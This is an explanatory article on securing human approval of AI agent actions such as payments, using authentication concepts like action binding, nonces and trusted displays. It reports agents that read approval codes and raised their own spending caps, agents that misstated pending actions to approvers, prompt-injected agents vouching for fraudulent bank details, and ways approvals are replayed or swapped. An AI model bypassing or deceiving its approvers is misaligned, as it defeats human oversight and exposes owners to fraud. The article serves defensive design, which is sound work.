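# Human approval of high-stakes AI agent actions: using authentication protocols to resist deception

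## What a human approval has to prove

Human approval of AI agent actions is a safeguard in which software stops before a consequential step, such as a payment, a deletion or a change of permissions, and waits for a person to consent. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can read e-mail, query a database, run commands and move money, usually with credentials its owner has given it. Approval steps are already common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems used some form of approval step.

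Most of the techniques for making such an approval trustworthy come from authentication, the part of computer security that proves who is at the other end of a connection, but they have to be adapted for agents. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, existing authentication models assume a human is acting directly, and there is no consistent way to verify what a user intended when an agent acts instead. The alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, has two working groups drafting specifications for agents.

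### How a request reaches the approver

An agent acts by producing a tool call, which contains the name of a function and the values to pass to it, such as a payment function with an amount and an account number. Software between the model and the bank flags the call as needing consent, pauses it, sends a request to a person, called the *approver*, and resumes it if the approver consents.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) describes how products pause for human approval in different places. Agent harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools, pause on the machine where the agent runs. With browser agents, the prompt may come from the browser or from the website the agent is visiting. Agent wallets leave the decision to a remote service, which enforces the spending limit and asks the owner before changing it. In a harness, approval is a signal from code on the same machine,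 so an agent with enough access to that machine can produce the signal itself or turn off the approval step. A remote service is harder to subvert, but it adds little protection if its confirmation codes go to an inbox the agent can read.

A stronger arrangement puts a *gateway* between the agent and the resource. The gateway is a trusted component, outside the agent's control, that holds the credentials and carries out approved actions. It can build an *action record* from the call it receives, which is a complete and standardised description of what will happen if the approver agrees.

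Without an action record, the approver depends on text that the agent wrote. That text usually mixes *narration*, the agent's description of what the proposed action does, with *justification*, its reasons for taking the action. The gateway can check the narration against the call, but the call contains nothing that could confirm or refute the justification, which concerns e-mails, contracts and deadlines.

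### A supplier with a new bank account

In a hypothetical case, an accounts agent asks to pay a supplier 48,600 euros into an account ending in 9032, but the supplier's account on file ends in 4417. The agent says that the supplier e-mailed a change of bank and that a penalty falls due at 17:00, but much of the information in this request could be false.

| What the approver takes to be true | How it could be false | Can the gateway tell from the call? |
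|---|---|---|
| The payment is 48,600 euros, to an account ending in 9032 | The call contains another amount, another account or an extra payee | Yes |
| The account ending in 9032 belongs to the supplier | It belongs to a fraudster, or to a different supplier whose details the agent mixed up | No |
| The supplier e-mailed a change of bank | No such message exists, an impostor wrote it, or an intruder sent it from the supplier's real mailbox | No |
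| A penalty falls due at 17:00 | The contract has no such clause, or somebody invented the deadline to hurry the approver | No |
| The company owes the money | The invoice is a forgery, or the company has already paid it | No |

All of it could also be true. Suppliers do change banks, and an approver who refuses every such request will eventually incur a real penalty. The account on file, 4417, is a useful point of comparison only if the agent cannot edit the supplier records.

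Breckenridge and colleagues name three reasons why an agent may act against its user: hallucination, prompt injection and misalignment. The same three can corrupt the agent's account of an action. Hallucination is an error in which the model confidently states something baseless, such as a penalty clause that no contract contains. Prompt injection means instructions planted in material that the agent reads. For example, an e-mail about new bank details might contain text that steers the agent into vouching for them, so that it presents a stranger's claim as its own finding. In misalignment, the model pursues something its user did not want and may deceive the user about it.

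The last possibility does not require malice or an attacker. Breckenridge and colleagues asked ten models to pay invoices that exceeded a spending cap and gave them access to the inbox where the wallet provider sent its approval codes. With no adversary present, nine of the ten read a code and raised their own cap in at least one of twenty runs. That experiment measured whether agents would bypass an approver, not whether they would lie to one. Practitioners have reported lying as well. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 disclosure by the security firm Checkmarx of agents that misstated pending actions to the people approving them.

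### Who approved, what they approved, and whether the reasons were true

An approval of the supplier payment can go wrong in three separate ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

An approval may come from someone other than the authorized approver. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* (2026) in which an outsider changed a display name to match the owner's. The agent accepted the outsider as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In another case from the study, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested it.

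Even when the right person approves an action, a different one may run. Kodathala and colleagues cite documented cases in released agent products where the executed call differed from the one the person had approved. In the supplier case, the person would approve a payment to 4417, but the money would go to 9032.

Or the right person approved exactly what ran, for reasons that were untrue.

Protocol theory has long kept questions of this kind apart. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication* (1990), set out rules for what a participant in a protocol is entitled to believe. Three of them matter here, with P as the recipient, Q as the sender and X as a statement:

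1. *Message meaning.* If P believes that a public key belongs to Q, and sees X signed with the matching private key, then P believes that Q once said X.
2. *Nonce verification.* If P also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current run of the protocol, then P believes that Q still believes X.
3. *Jurisdiction.* If P believes that Q is an authority on X, and that Q believes X, then P believes X.

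The gateway receives a signed, fresh instruction to pay 48,600 euros to 9032. The approver has authority over the company's payments, so all three rules are satisfied and the gateway may pay. If the agent sends the message "the supplier has changed bank", cryptography can establish that the agent said it, and said it just now, but the third rule fails because the agent is no authority on where a supplier banks. The second rule is also doubtful, since the logic assumes that participants believe what they send. Burrows and colleagues state that they make no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy participant, and an agent under suspicion has to be treated as one.

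### An adversary that includes the agent

Protocol designers judge a design against an imagined attacker with fixed powers. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) defines the standard one, a "saboteur" who can obtain any message that crosses the network, alter or replay it, and impersonate other users. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations with other users and accept theirs. The saboteur's only limit is that the cryptography is assumed to be perfect, so nobody can read an encrypted message without the key, and any remaining attack must come from the design of the protocol.

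In one of their examples, A encrypts a secret for B and sends it with A's name unencrypted alongside it. B replies by encrypting the secret for whoever is named. Nothing ties the name to the contents, so the saboteur can replace A's name with their own and receive the secret. Putting the sender's name inside the encryption fixes the flaw, but surprisingly, adding another layer of encryption to the fixed version makes it breakable again. A payment approval has a similar weakness to the original protocol if the approver's signature doesn't cover the account number.

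*Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (2026) still starts from the Dolev-Yao model, and adds an attacker who also gathers evidence from leaks. But Dolev and Yao placed the attacker on the network and trusted the honest users' machines. With AI agents, the machine at one end may itself be hostile.

Kodathala and colleagues therefore assume that the adversary controls the agent's memory and context, every tool the agent can invoke, every surface it can read or write (including the chat with its owner), the computer it runs on and any credential stored there. The adversary also chooses every call the agent makes and every word it uses to describe its actions. They trust only the gateway, the approver's own device and the signing hardware in that device.

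Breckenridge and colleagues derive an impossibility result from a similar assumption. Suppose that the agent controls the approver's computer, that every message between the approver and the service passes through that computer, and that the approver and the service share no secret at the outset. Then no protocol can both accept every honest approval and reject every forged one. The agent sees whatever the approver sees and can send whatever the approver could send, so it can work out the correct reply and send it without the approver's consent.

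Breckenridge and colleagues defend the worst-case assumption by pointing out that agents have already escaped sandboxes through configuration mistakes, and that models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. They accept that sandboxes, permission limits and screening for planted instructions are effective in many cases. The assumption also helps with ordinary errors, because an approval gate that stops a hostile agent also stops a confused one, and the designer does not need to know which of them wrote the request.

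The human approver needs modelling as well. In 2007 Carl Ellison proposed treating people as nodes in the protocol, and called the protocol together with its screens, conversations and human steps a "ceremony". He warned that "some secure protocols imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure" (abstract reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Ceremony Design and Analysis*, 2007). An approval step is a ceremony in this sense. Kodathala and colleagues assume an approver who is honest but possibly inattentive. Breckenridge and colleagues leave attention out and consider an approver who would like to hand the whole task to the agent.

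### Terms from authentication

A *digest* is a short fingerprint of data, computed with a hash function. Under the definition in the *Glossary* of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen digest, or two inputs that produce the same digest. Changing 4417 to 9032 in an action record changes the record's digest.

To create a *digital signature*, the approver's device signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key signed that digest. NIST notes that signatures do not protect against replay, so last month's signed approval would still verify today.

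That is why protocols add a *nonce*, a value that never repeats under the same key. A nonce can be predictable, so a counter would work. *Challenge-response* uses a value that must also be unpredictable, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The gateway sends a fresh value, the approver's device combines it with a secret (by signing it, for example), and the gateway checks the answer.

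*Replay* means reusing an old valid response, and a fresh challenge prevents it. *Relay* means passing a live response through an impostor, and a fresh challenge doesn't prevent it because the response is new. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* does not count typed codes as phishing-resistant because typing a code does not bind it to a particular session, so an impostor who receives one can pass it on.

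*Out-of-band confirmation* uses a channel separate from the one that carried the request, such as an app on the approver's phone. NIST allows both channels to end on the same device, as long as the device does not leak information between them without the user's participation. NIST prohibits e-mail for this purpose. If the agent can read and write on both channels, they are not effectively separate.

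*Channel binding* adds an identifier of the connection to the data the device authenticates. A response made for a connection to an impostor therefore fails on the connection to the genuine gateway. The IETF's *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* describes the purpose as preventing an attacker from sitting between two layers of security that each appear sound. Passkeys, which are signing keys held on a user's device, have a similar effect because each key is tied to a site's name. Neither method helps if the agent controls the approver's end of a genuine connection.

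### The two-part test

Kodathala and colleagues reduce the requirements to two conditions. Compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must be valid only for the exact action that executes, a property called *action binding*. They take the first condition from multi-factor sign-in, where a second factor is useful only if an attacker who has the first cannot reach it. The second comes from *dynamic linking*, the European payment rule that an authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee shown to the payer.

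Their formal version covers both conditions at once. For any efficient attacker with the agent's powers, and an honest approver, the probability that an action executes without the approver having approved it must be negligible. (Approval may take the form of a signed standing permission whose limits the action satisfies.) They list six ways for a mechanism to fall short:

- The agent can read or reconstruct an accepted response.
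- The agent can forge one.
- The reply travels over something the agent controls, so it can answer in the approver's place.
- The agent's text can alter what the approver sees, outside an area marked as untrusted.
- A response to one action can release a different action.
- One response can release an action twice, or in another session.

A mechanism with any of these weaknesses counts as a single factor against the agent, whatever hardware it uses. A passkey stored on the agent's own computer fails, although it would count as a possession factor in ordinary sign-in.

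Common approval steps don't reliably prove that a human approved this particular supplier payment. If the approver types "yes" in the agent's chat, the agent or anyone else who can write there could have typed it. An approval card on the approver's phone keeps them from making the click, but if the agent wrote the card, it may show 4417 while the call contains 9032. A one-time code isn't tied to an account, so it can unlock either payment. Consent to a whole session covers this transfer and whatever the agent tries next.

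Breckenridge and colleagues also require completeness, which means that the service must accept an honest approval. Without this requirement, a service that refused every approval would pass the two-part test, even though it would block all payments to suppliers.

The test also has a limit, which Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge. They describe independence from the agent as necessary but not sufficient, and their threat model excludes a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully. A deceived person can approve the same kind of action without knowing that it is harmful. Suppose that the gateway shows 48,600 euros and an account ending in 9032 on a *trusted display*, a screen whose contents the agent can neither write nor imitate. The approver reads it, remembers the e-mail about the change of bank, notices that it is 16:40 and signs. The signature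 is genuine and fresh, it covers that exact payment, and the gateway makes the payment once. If an impostor wrote the e-mail, the money goes to the impostor even though both conditions of the test are satisfied. Neither condition requires anyone to check the account with the supplier, who could have said where it banks.

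## Tie the approval to the exact action

Action binding uses old, fast cryptography. Choosing what to sign is harder, because a signature protects only the details it covers.

### From tool call to payment

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) as the defended case in their experiments. They call it "deliberately conventional", which makes it a convenient model. When the accounts agent asks to pay the supplier, a gateway of this kind works as follows:

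1. The gateway turns the call into an action record with typed fields, and refuses the call if it contains a field that the payment tool does not define.
2. It writes the record in a standard form, so that the same record always produces the same bytes.
3. It computes the digest, stores the record, and gives the agent nothing except an identifier for the pending request.
4. It shows the record on the approver's phone and sends the phone a challenge, which is a hash of the digest, the identifier and a nonce.
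5. The approver's passkey signs the challenge. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the record it stored in step 3.

The record for the supplier payment might look like this:

| Field | Value | Why it has to be exact |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and kind of action | Bank transfer, "pay" | The approval should not release a deletion |
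| Paying account | Full account number | The company may also hold money for clients |
| Payee account | Full account number, ending in 9032 | Many accounts end in 9032 |
| Amount | 4,860,000 cents | "48.600" is 48,600 in German notation and 48.6 in English |
| Currency | EUR | The same number in another currency is another sum |
| Payment reference | The invoice number | The supplier may credit the wrong invoice |
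| Agent and session | Accounts agent, this session | Another agent should not be able to use the approval |
| Issued and expires | 16:38 and 16:53 | An unused approval should not work next week |

The expiry time is part of the record, so the signature covers it as well.

Typed fields block some simple attacks. In one that Kodathala and colleagues tried, the agent puts 10,000 in one field and minus 10,000 in another, so a check that adds up the amounts gets a total near zero. ASU accepts only one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together. Another attack puts a second recipient in a field that a display or limit check might not cover, such as the blind-copy line of an e-mail. ASU counts every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target of the action.

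The standard form matters because two programs can write the same record with different spacing or field order, and then the digests differ. ASU uses RFC 8785, a published scheme that fixes these choices. Decimals are a common source of trouble. Microsoft's approval design, which is otherwise close to ASU, writes them in Python's own format, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample values would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. That mismatch leads to a refusal, not a wrong payment. Using whole cents avoids it, but even a specification that uses them can contain mistakes. The *Payment Mandate* page of AP2, a payment protocol for agents, defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, yet the example beside the definition gives 100.50. A strict program would reject that value, and a lenient one might read it as about a dollar.

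The challenge must also be unambiguous, so ASU labels each part before hashing. If the gateway joined the identifier and the nonce end to end without labels, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would produce the same bytes as identifier 123 with nonce 45, and one signature would be valid for both requests.

These steps take little computing time. On a laptop, ASU took 3.5 milliseconds to turn a call into a pending request and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey approval, excluding network delays and human reading time.

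### When the account changes after approval

Suppose the approver signs for a payment to 4417, the account on file, and the agent then resubmits the call with account 9032. The gateway computes the digest of the new call, finds that it differs from the signed digest, and refuses the call. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway pays 4417, because that is the account in its stored record. The agent can open a new request for 9032, but the approver will then see that request with the new account on it.

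A weaker gateway records "approved: yes" for the session and takes the account number from the agent's second call. It then pays account 9032, and its log contains a genuine approval.

Making each approval single-use protects against accidents as much as attacks. After a network timeout, an honest agent may send its request again. If two copies arrive together and the gateway checks the approval before marking it as used, both may pass the check, and the company then pays twice, for a total of 97,200 euros. The gateway therefore has to check and mark the approval in one indivisible step. A crash between marking and paying would leave the supplier unpaid until the approver signs again, but that is usually better than paying twice.

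### Dynamic linking as a legal model

European payment law has required something similar for years. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four conditions for banks and other payment firms:

- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
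- The code that the firm accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- "Any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates the code.

The firm must also protect the amount, the payee and whatever the payer sees on screen throughout the process. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, and its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), names one-time passwords and digital signatures among the possible solutions. A one-time password can therefore comply, but only if the firm ties it to the transaction.

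*Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a question about the rule answered by the European Banking Authority (EBA), concerns hardware tokens that accept only digits and so cannot process a full IBAN (international bank account number). The EBA answered that the code may include a meaningful part of the IBAN, or none of it, as long as the firm meets the four conditions. This means the firm may keep the link between code and payee on its own server. That is workable for a bank, but it leaves weaker evidence, because nobody can tell from the code alone which account the payer agreed to. An approval gateway whose approvers use passkeys doesn't have this hardware limit, so it has no good reason to sign less than the whole record.

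Batch payments show why an auditor has to read a binding rule literally. Article 5 requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total amount and the payees. The EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* adds that the firm must link the code to every payee and that the payer should be able to check the list. Under that wording, someone could move 10,000 euros from one listed supplier to another without changing the total or the list. A gateway that handles batches should therefore sign each payee together with its amount.

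New EU legislation will succeed this rule. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the EU Council adopted the third Payment Services Directive and a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. In April, the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) expected them to apply from the first half of 2028, assuming publication by early summer and a 21-month transition. The Council acted months after early summer, so late 2028 now looks like the earliest realistic date.

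Article 5 mentions only the amount and the payee. Those are nearly enough for a transfer, but an e-mail, a deletion or a change of permissions has other details that matter just as much, and agent designers have had to decide which of them to bind to the approval.

### Four designs for agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs a checkout containing the items and the price. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate, then shows the purchase to the user and obtains two mandates, one for the merchant and one for the parties that handle the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so a thief cannot use a stolen payment mandate for another purchase. If the user will be absent, they sign an *open* mandate with limits and the agent's public key,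 and the agent later signs the specific purchase.

OAuth is the standard applications use to get limited access to someone's account through a token. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) lets the application request permission for something as specific as one payment to one payee, instead of broad access. According to Kodathala and colleagues, products for agents combine this extension with CIBA, a companion standard that sends the request to the user's phone.

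*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that standardises internet protocols. It proposes that the service the agent calls, such as an airline or a bank, should pause the request and write its own description of the action. A separate confirmation server fetches that description, shows it to the user and returns the user's answer. The draft is mainly concerned with hallucination, such as when an agent books business class for a user who wanted coach.

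Microsoft accepted its design, an architecture record called ADR 0030, for its Agent Governance Toolkit in June 2026. Kodathala and colleagues report that the design hashes the whole action, uses each approval only once, refuses the action whenever a check fails, and does not count a language model's output as human approval.

| Design | Signed content | Signer | What stays unbound |
|---|---|---|---|
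| AP2, user present | Hash of the checkout, payee, amount, payment method | The user's key, or a trusted agent provider's | How the agent arrived at the purchase; the expiry time is optional |
| AP2, user absent | Limits and the agent's key, then the specific purchase | The user or provider signs the limits, the agent signs the purchase | Everything the limits leave open |
| RFC 9396 with CIBA | No user signature; the server issues a token for the requested details | None on the user's side | Whether the details are accurate, since the requesting application supplies them; who holds the token |
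| CHEQ | Operation, parameters and explanations | The service, then the confirmation server | The user's own key; the sample object has no expiry or single-use identifier |
| ADR 0030 | No approver's signature; the toolkit compares hashes | None | What the approver sees and where they answer, which the host application decides |

These gaps matter most when the parties disagree afterwards. If the approver of the supplier payment denies having agreed to it, a company using ADR 0030 can produce its own log. Under CHEQ, it can show that the confirmation server recorded an approval, but the draft expired in January 2026 with the format of that record's signature still "TBD". A token under RFC 9396 is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. AP2 comes closest to a signature by the person, but the signing key may belong to a company that runs agents, in which case evidence of the user's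 consent depends on trusting that company.

CHEQ has an advantage that the others mostly lack, because the party that will carry out the action also describes it. For example, an airline knows the fare, but a gateway that receives only the agent's call may not have that information.

The strongest of these designs already prevent one action from being swapped for another. Kodathala and colleagues ran their binding attacks against AP2's limit checks and Microsoft's toolkit, and both rejected substituted actions.

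### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid AP2 signature may not reflect what the user wanted. A mandate protects the transaction only once it is signed. Before then, the agent assembles the mandate's contents from catalogue text, tool results and messages from other agents, none of which AP2 signs. An attacker who can influence these inputs can change what the user signs without forging anything.

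In the paper's worked case, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for at most 50 dollars and then leaves. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorization for up to 80 dollars, and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and no payee. The agent copies this into the open mandate, which now allows a payment of up to 80 dollars to anyone. A second agent is supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request, but after a recent change to its prompt it accepts deviations that seem to have an explanation. The trusted surface presents the 80-dollar ceiling and the missing payee restriction as headroom for checkout. The user, who has received no warning, signs. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the camera, and the charge passes every signature and limit check.

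The trusted surface showed all the signed fields, so this is more than a display fault. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* anticipates part of the problem. It treats prompt injection as infeasible to prevent and every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on the mandate's limits to cap the loss, but in the camera case the attacker helped set those limits.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one kind of deployment. They built their own testbed because no complete public AP2 deployment existed, so their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how common they will be. As a fix, they propose that the trusted surface reject a ceiling above the user's limit, and reject a missing payee restriction unless the user explicitly agreed to omit it. This would work only if the surface had a copy of the user's limit that did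 not pass through the agent.

The supplier payment has the same weakness if 9032 came from an impostor's e-mail.

### What agent software binds today

Many developers' approval steps do not bind the approval to the action at all. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, meaning harnesses and the libraries behind them. They ran nine with a stand-in for the model and reviewed the tenth from its released code. For each approval mechanism, they tried to change the action after it was approved, either through the documented function for resuming a paused run or by editing the storage that holds paused runs. Of the eight cases where they could measure binding, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

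The OpenAI Agents SDK passed because it rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones. When a person approves code in AutoGen, it runs exactly that code. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, keeps the arguments on the server. Google's ADK refused all five mismatched confirmations but was vulnerable to anyone who could write to its session store. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, and Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, later code can alter arguments that earlier code approved, a gap the researchers rated low in severity.

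The single-use limit also failed in five cases. An approval worked only once in normal operation, but it worked again after somebody rolled back the saved state, because it had no nonce or expiry of its own. The researchers judged that none of the runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

These are defaults, and a careful team can close several of the gaps. But published advisories are not a reliable guide to which versions are safe. An earlier report listed Agno's substitution flaw as affecting versions up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

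They then measured what binding adds, using scripted attacks, simulated approvers and a mock ledger that recorded what actually ran. The comparison was a passkey approval on a separate device that covered the whole session and named no action. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against an approver model that reads the main fields of the request and sometimes misses a change:

| Attack after approval | Session-wide passkey approval | ASU |
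|---|---|---|
| Changing the arguments | 100% | 0% |
| Replaying a used approval | 100% | 0% |
| Stretching a standing permission to a new recipient | 100% | 0% |
| Redirecting a file link | 100% | 0% |

One-time codes did no better against attacks that changed arguments or redirected links, which succeeded every time. The researchers describe this result as expected, and it is nearly true by definition, since an approval that doesn't specify an action can be used for any action. They also proved the binding properties formally. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a passkey on a separate phone, though strong for signing in, doesn't stop these attacks unless it signs the action.

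### Choosing fields that capture the effect

A digest covers the description of a request, but harm comes from the action's effect. The description of a transfer to a full account number matches its effect almost exactly, but for many other actions the effect differs from the description.

The digest can match even when the action has changed, commonly because the record contains a name that is looked up later. Suppose the payment tool takes a supplier number, say 311, and looks up the bank account when it pays. The approver signs for supplier 311 while the file lists account 4417, somebody edits the file, and the gateway pays account 9032. The digest still matches because the supplier number hasn't changed. Symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files, cause the same problem. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Wiz of coding agents that resolved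 a link differently from what the approval dialog had shown. The remedy is to look up the name before asking for approval and put the result in the record. ASU does this for links, but only when the gateway's own machine carries out the action. For files stored elsewhere, it would have to rely on another system to resolve the link.

The payee field can have the same flaw. Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate may name only an online marketplace as the merchant, while a seller behind it sets the price and supplies the goods. The mandate then fixes who receives the payment but not which seller the user is dealing with.

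Commands are harder still, because an approval of "python3 deploy.py" covers the script's name but not its contents. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, built a prototype that works out a command's effects without relying on the agent's description. It undoes common disguises, reads any script the command calls, and labels as uninspectable anything it cannot classify. Weng tested it on two collections compiled by other people. It let through as harmless 10.0% of 1,330 ways of abusing ordinary programs, all of them using programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable. A shorter trusted list would let less abuse through but interrupt people even more often. The prototype also assumes that every command passes through it, but Weng did not build a mechanism to enforce this.

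Those figures suggest that better analysis alone will not make a general command line safe to approve. Where the stakes justify it, a designer can instead give the agent narrow tools with fixed fields, such as one that pays an invoice, and no access to the command line.

Some effects depend on things that change between approval and execution. "Delete all invoices from before 2019" covers whatever is in the database when it runs, and "share this folder with the finance group" depends on who is in the group that day. The gateway can record the list of invoices or members, check it again just before acting, and refuse if it has changed. AP2 does something similar for purchases. The merchant must check that the mandate matches the latest version of the checkout, so a price change sends the agent back for a new approval.

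In the supplier case, a colleague might pay the same invoice by another route at 16:45. A signature from 16:40 would still be valid, so the gateway should check, immediately before sending the money, that the invoice is still unpaid. Busy systems change constantly, though, and a gateway that refuses after every irrelevant change will exhaust its approvers, so the designer has to decide which changes would have altered the approver's answer.

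### Standing permissions

A standing permission lets the approver sign once for a set of actions, such as monthly rent payments, instead of signing for each one. The signature then covers the limits of the set.

In ASU, the approver can tick "allow similar" on a request. The gateway, not the agent, writes the permission from the approved record, and the passkey signs a challenge that includes the permission's digest. Every field keeps its approved value unless the permission explicitly lets it vary. An amount can vary up to a cap and text up to a set length, but a recipient, account, file path or web address can never vary. The permission applies to one tool in one session, limits the number of uses and the total, and has an expiry.

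AP2's open mandates are more flexible. The user can restrict the payees, the amount, the total budget, the dates and the frequency, for example to monthly payments with a maximum of twelve. Each restriction is optional, and leaving one out removes that limit. The merchant in the camera case exploited such an omission. Enforcing a budget also requires a running total. Kodathala and colleagues found that when the application built on AP2 does not store one, two payments that each fit the budget both go through, even if together they exceed it.

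Responsibility for preventing overlapping purchases is also oddly placed, because AP2 gives the only binding duty to the shopping agent, which its designers treat as a potential attacker. The agent must not sign several purchases at once against the same open mandate, while credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject such purchases but don't have to. An auditor should check that whoever releases the money enforces the limit.

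Standing permissions also make a single careless decision more harmful. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, the approver approved requests without reading them 30% of the time. Attempts to redirect a payment or message to a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time when every request needed its own approval, and 70% of the time under ASU with standing permissions, because one careless approval also covered later uses. For the approver model that did read requests, standing permissions reduced the attacks' success rate from 20% to zero. The error rates are assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

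For the supplier, a sensible permission might allow payments of up to 50,000 euros a month to the account ending in 4417, identified by its full number. Routine invoices would go through without interruption, and a request to pay the account ending in 9032 would go to a person for approval. If the permission named only the supplier, it would also cover the new account, and the agent would pay the 48,600 euros without anyone seeing the change.

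## Show the approver the action itself

A signature proves which data a key signed, but not what the key's owner saw. If the screen shows account 4417 while the action record contains 9032, the company has a valid signature for a payment that nobody agreed to.

Kodathala and colleagues demonstrated this in their formal model of ASU, which assumes that the approver decides from the fields the gateway displays. When they removed that assumption, the proof software found an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice" and the approver agrees. The signature guarantees still held because the device had signed the real payment.

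Researchers who study digital signatures call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen wrote about it in 1998 for signed electronic documents. About a decade later, IBM applied the idea to online banking with ZTIC, a USB device with its own small screen and buttons. The device opens an encrypted connection to the bank, shows the payment details the bank has received, and waits for the customer to confirm them. Malware on the customer's computer can't change what the device displays, so the customer can spot an altered payment before confirming it.

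According to Weng, agents make this harder in two ways. The program that normally writes the description is the one that might be hostile, whereas in banking it is the customer's computer. An agent's action may also be a command wrapped in several layers of encoding, while a payment is easy to read once decoded.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Two other executives also had to sign, according to a New York Times interview reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Half an hour later, Bybit's finance chief called to say that all the ether was gone. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to the North Korean government, had taken about $1.46 billion, more than in any earlier cryptocurrency theft.

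Bybit kept this ether in a wallet made by a company called Safe. This wallet is a program on the Ethereum network that releases money only after a request has been signed with three authorised keys. Signers read each request on Safe's website and sign it with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key and has its own screen.

The security firm Sygnia traced the theft to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's, as reported in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer and stolen session tokens, the temporary keys that keep someone signed in, which let them bypass multi-factor sign-in. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they kept to the developer's working hours to avoid notice. They altered Safe's website on 19 February, two days before the theft,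 according to Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025).

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, written for the security firm NCC Group by Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), describes how the altered website code worked. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a transfer, the code sent different data to the signer's device, then put the original data back on the page after the device had signed. The website worked normally for other customers.

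| | Request on Safe's website | Data the signers' devices signed |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Transfer of ether | Run another program's code inside the wallet |
| Destination | The address Bybit intended | A program the attackers had written |
| Amount | The sum Bybit intended | Zero |
| Operation field | 0 | 1 |

The attack depended on the operation field, which was set to 1. That value makes the wallet run outside code with full access to the wallet's storage. The attackers had made their code look like an ordinary token transfer, but it overwrote the address where the wallet finds its program. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' program, which contained functions for emptying the wallet.

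In a livestream about two hours after the theft, Zhou described what he had seen. According to CertiK, a blockchain security firm, he had checked that the web address was Safe's, and the page showed the correct destination and data. He had not checked the data on his Ledger hardware wallet before signing. Rivas and colleagues infer from the code that the other signers also saw the intended transfer on the page.

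What the devices displayed is less certain. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed it by sending both requests to a different model, a Trezor. It listed the fields of each message, including the destination and the operation, but showed the inner action as a long string of code that a person can't read. A device that didn't support this message format would have shown even less. A signer who knew what the operation field meant could have noticed the 1, though this was weak evidence, since Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same kind on 14 January. It is therefore true but a bit unfair to say that the signer should have read the device. An expert could have seen from it that something was different, but nobody could have seen that the wallet was about to change hands.

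Requiring three signatures gave no more protection here than requiring one, because all three signers relied on the same altered website and approved a transfer that looked correct. Requiring several signers does help when a thief steals one key or one signer is dishonest.

Safe's servers could also have caught the deception. The code restored the original data after each signature, so the servers received a transfer with a signature that did not match it, and they accepted the pair. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe now rejects such mismatches.

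CertiK describes a similar theft before Bybit, in which Radiant Capital lost about 50 million dollars in October 2024. Malware on developers' machines made the screen show one transaction while the device signed another. Manual review and a simulation of the transaction both failed to reveal the mismatch.

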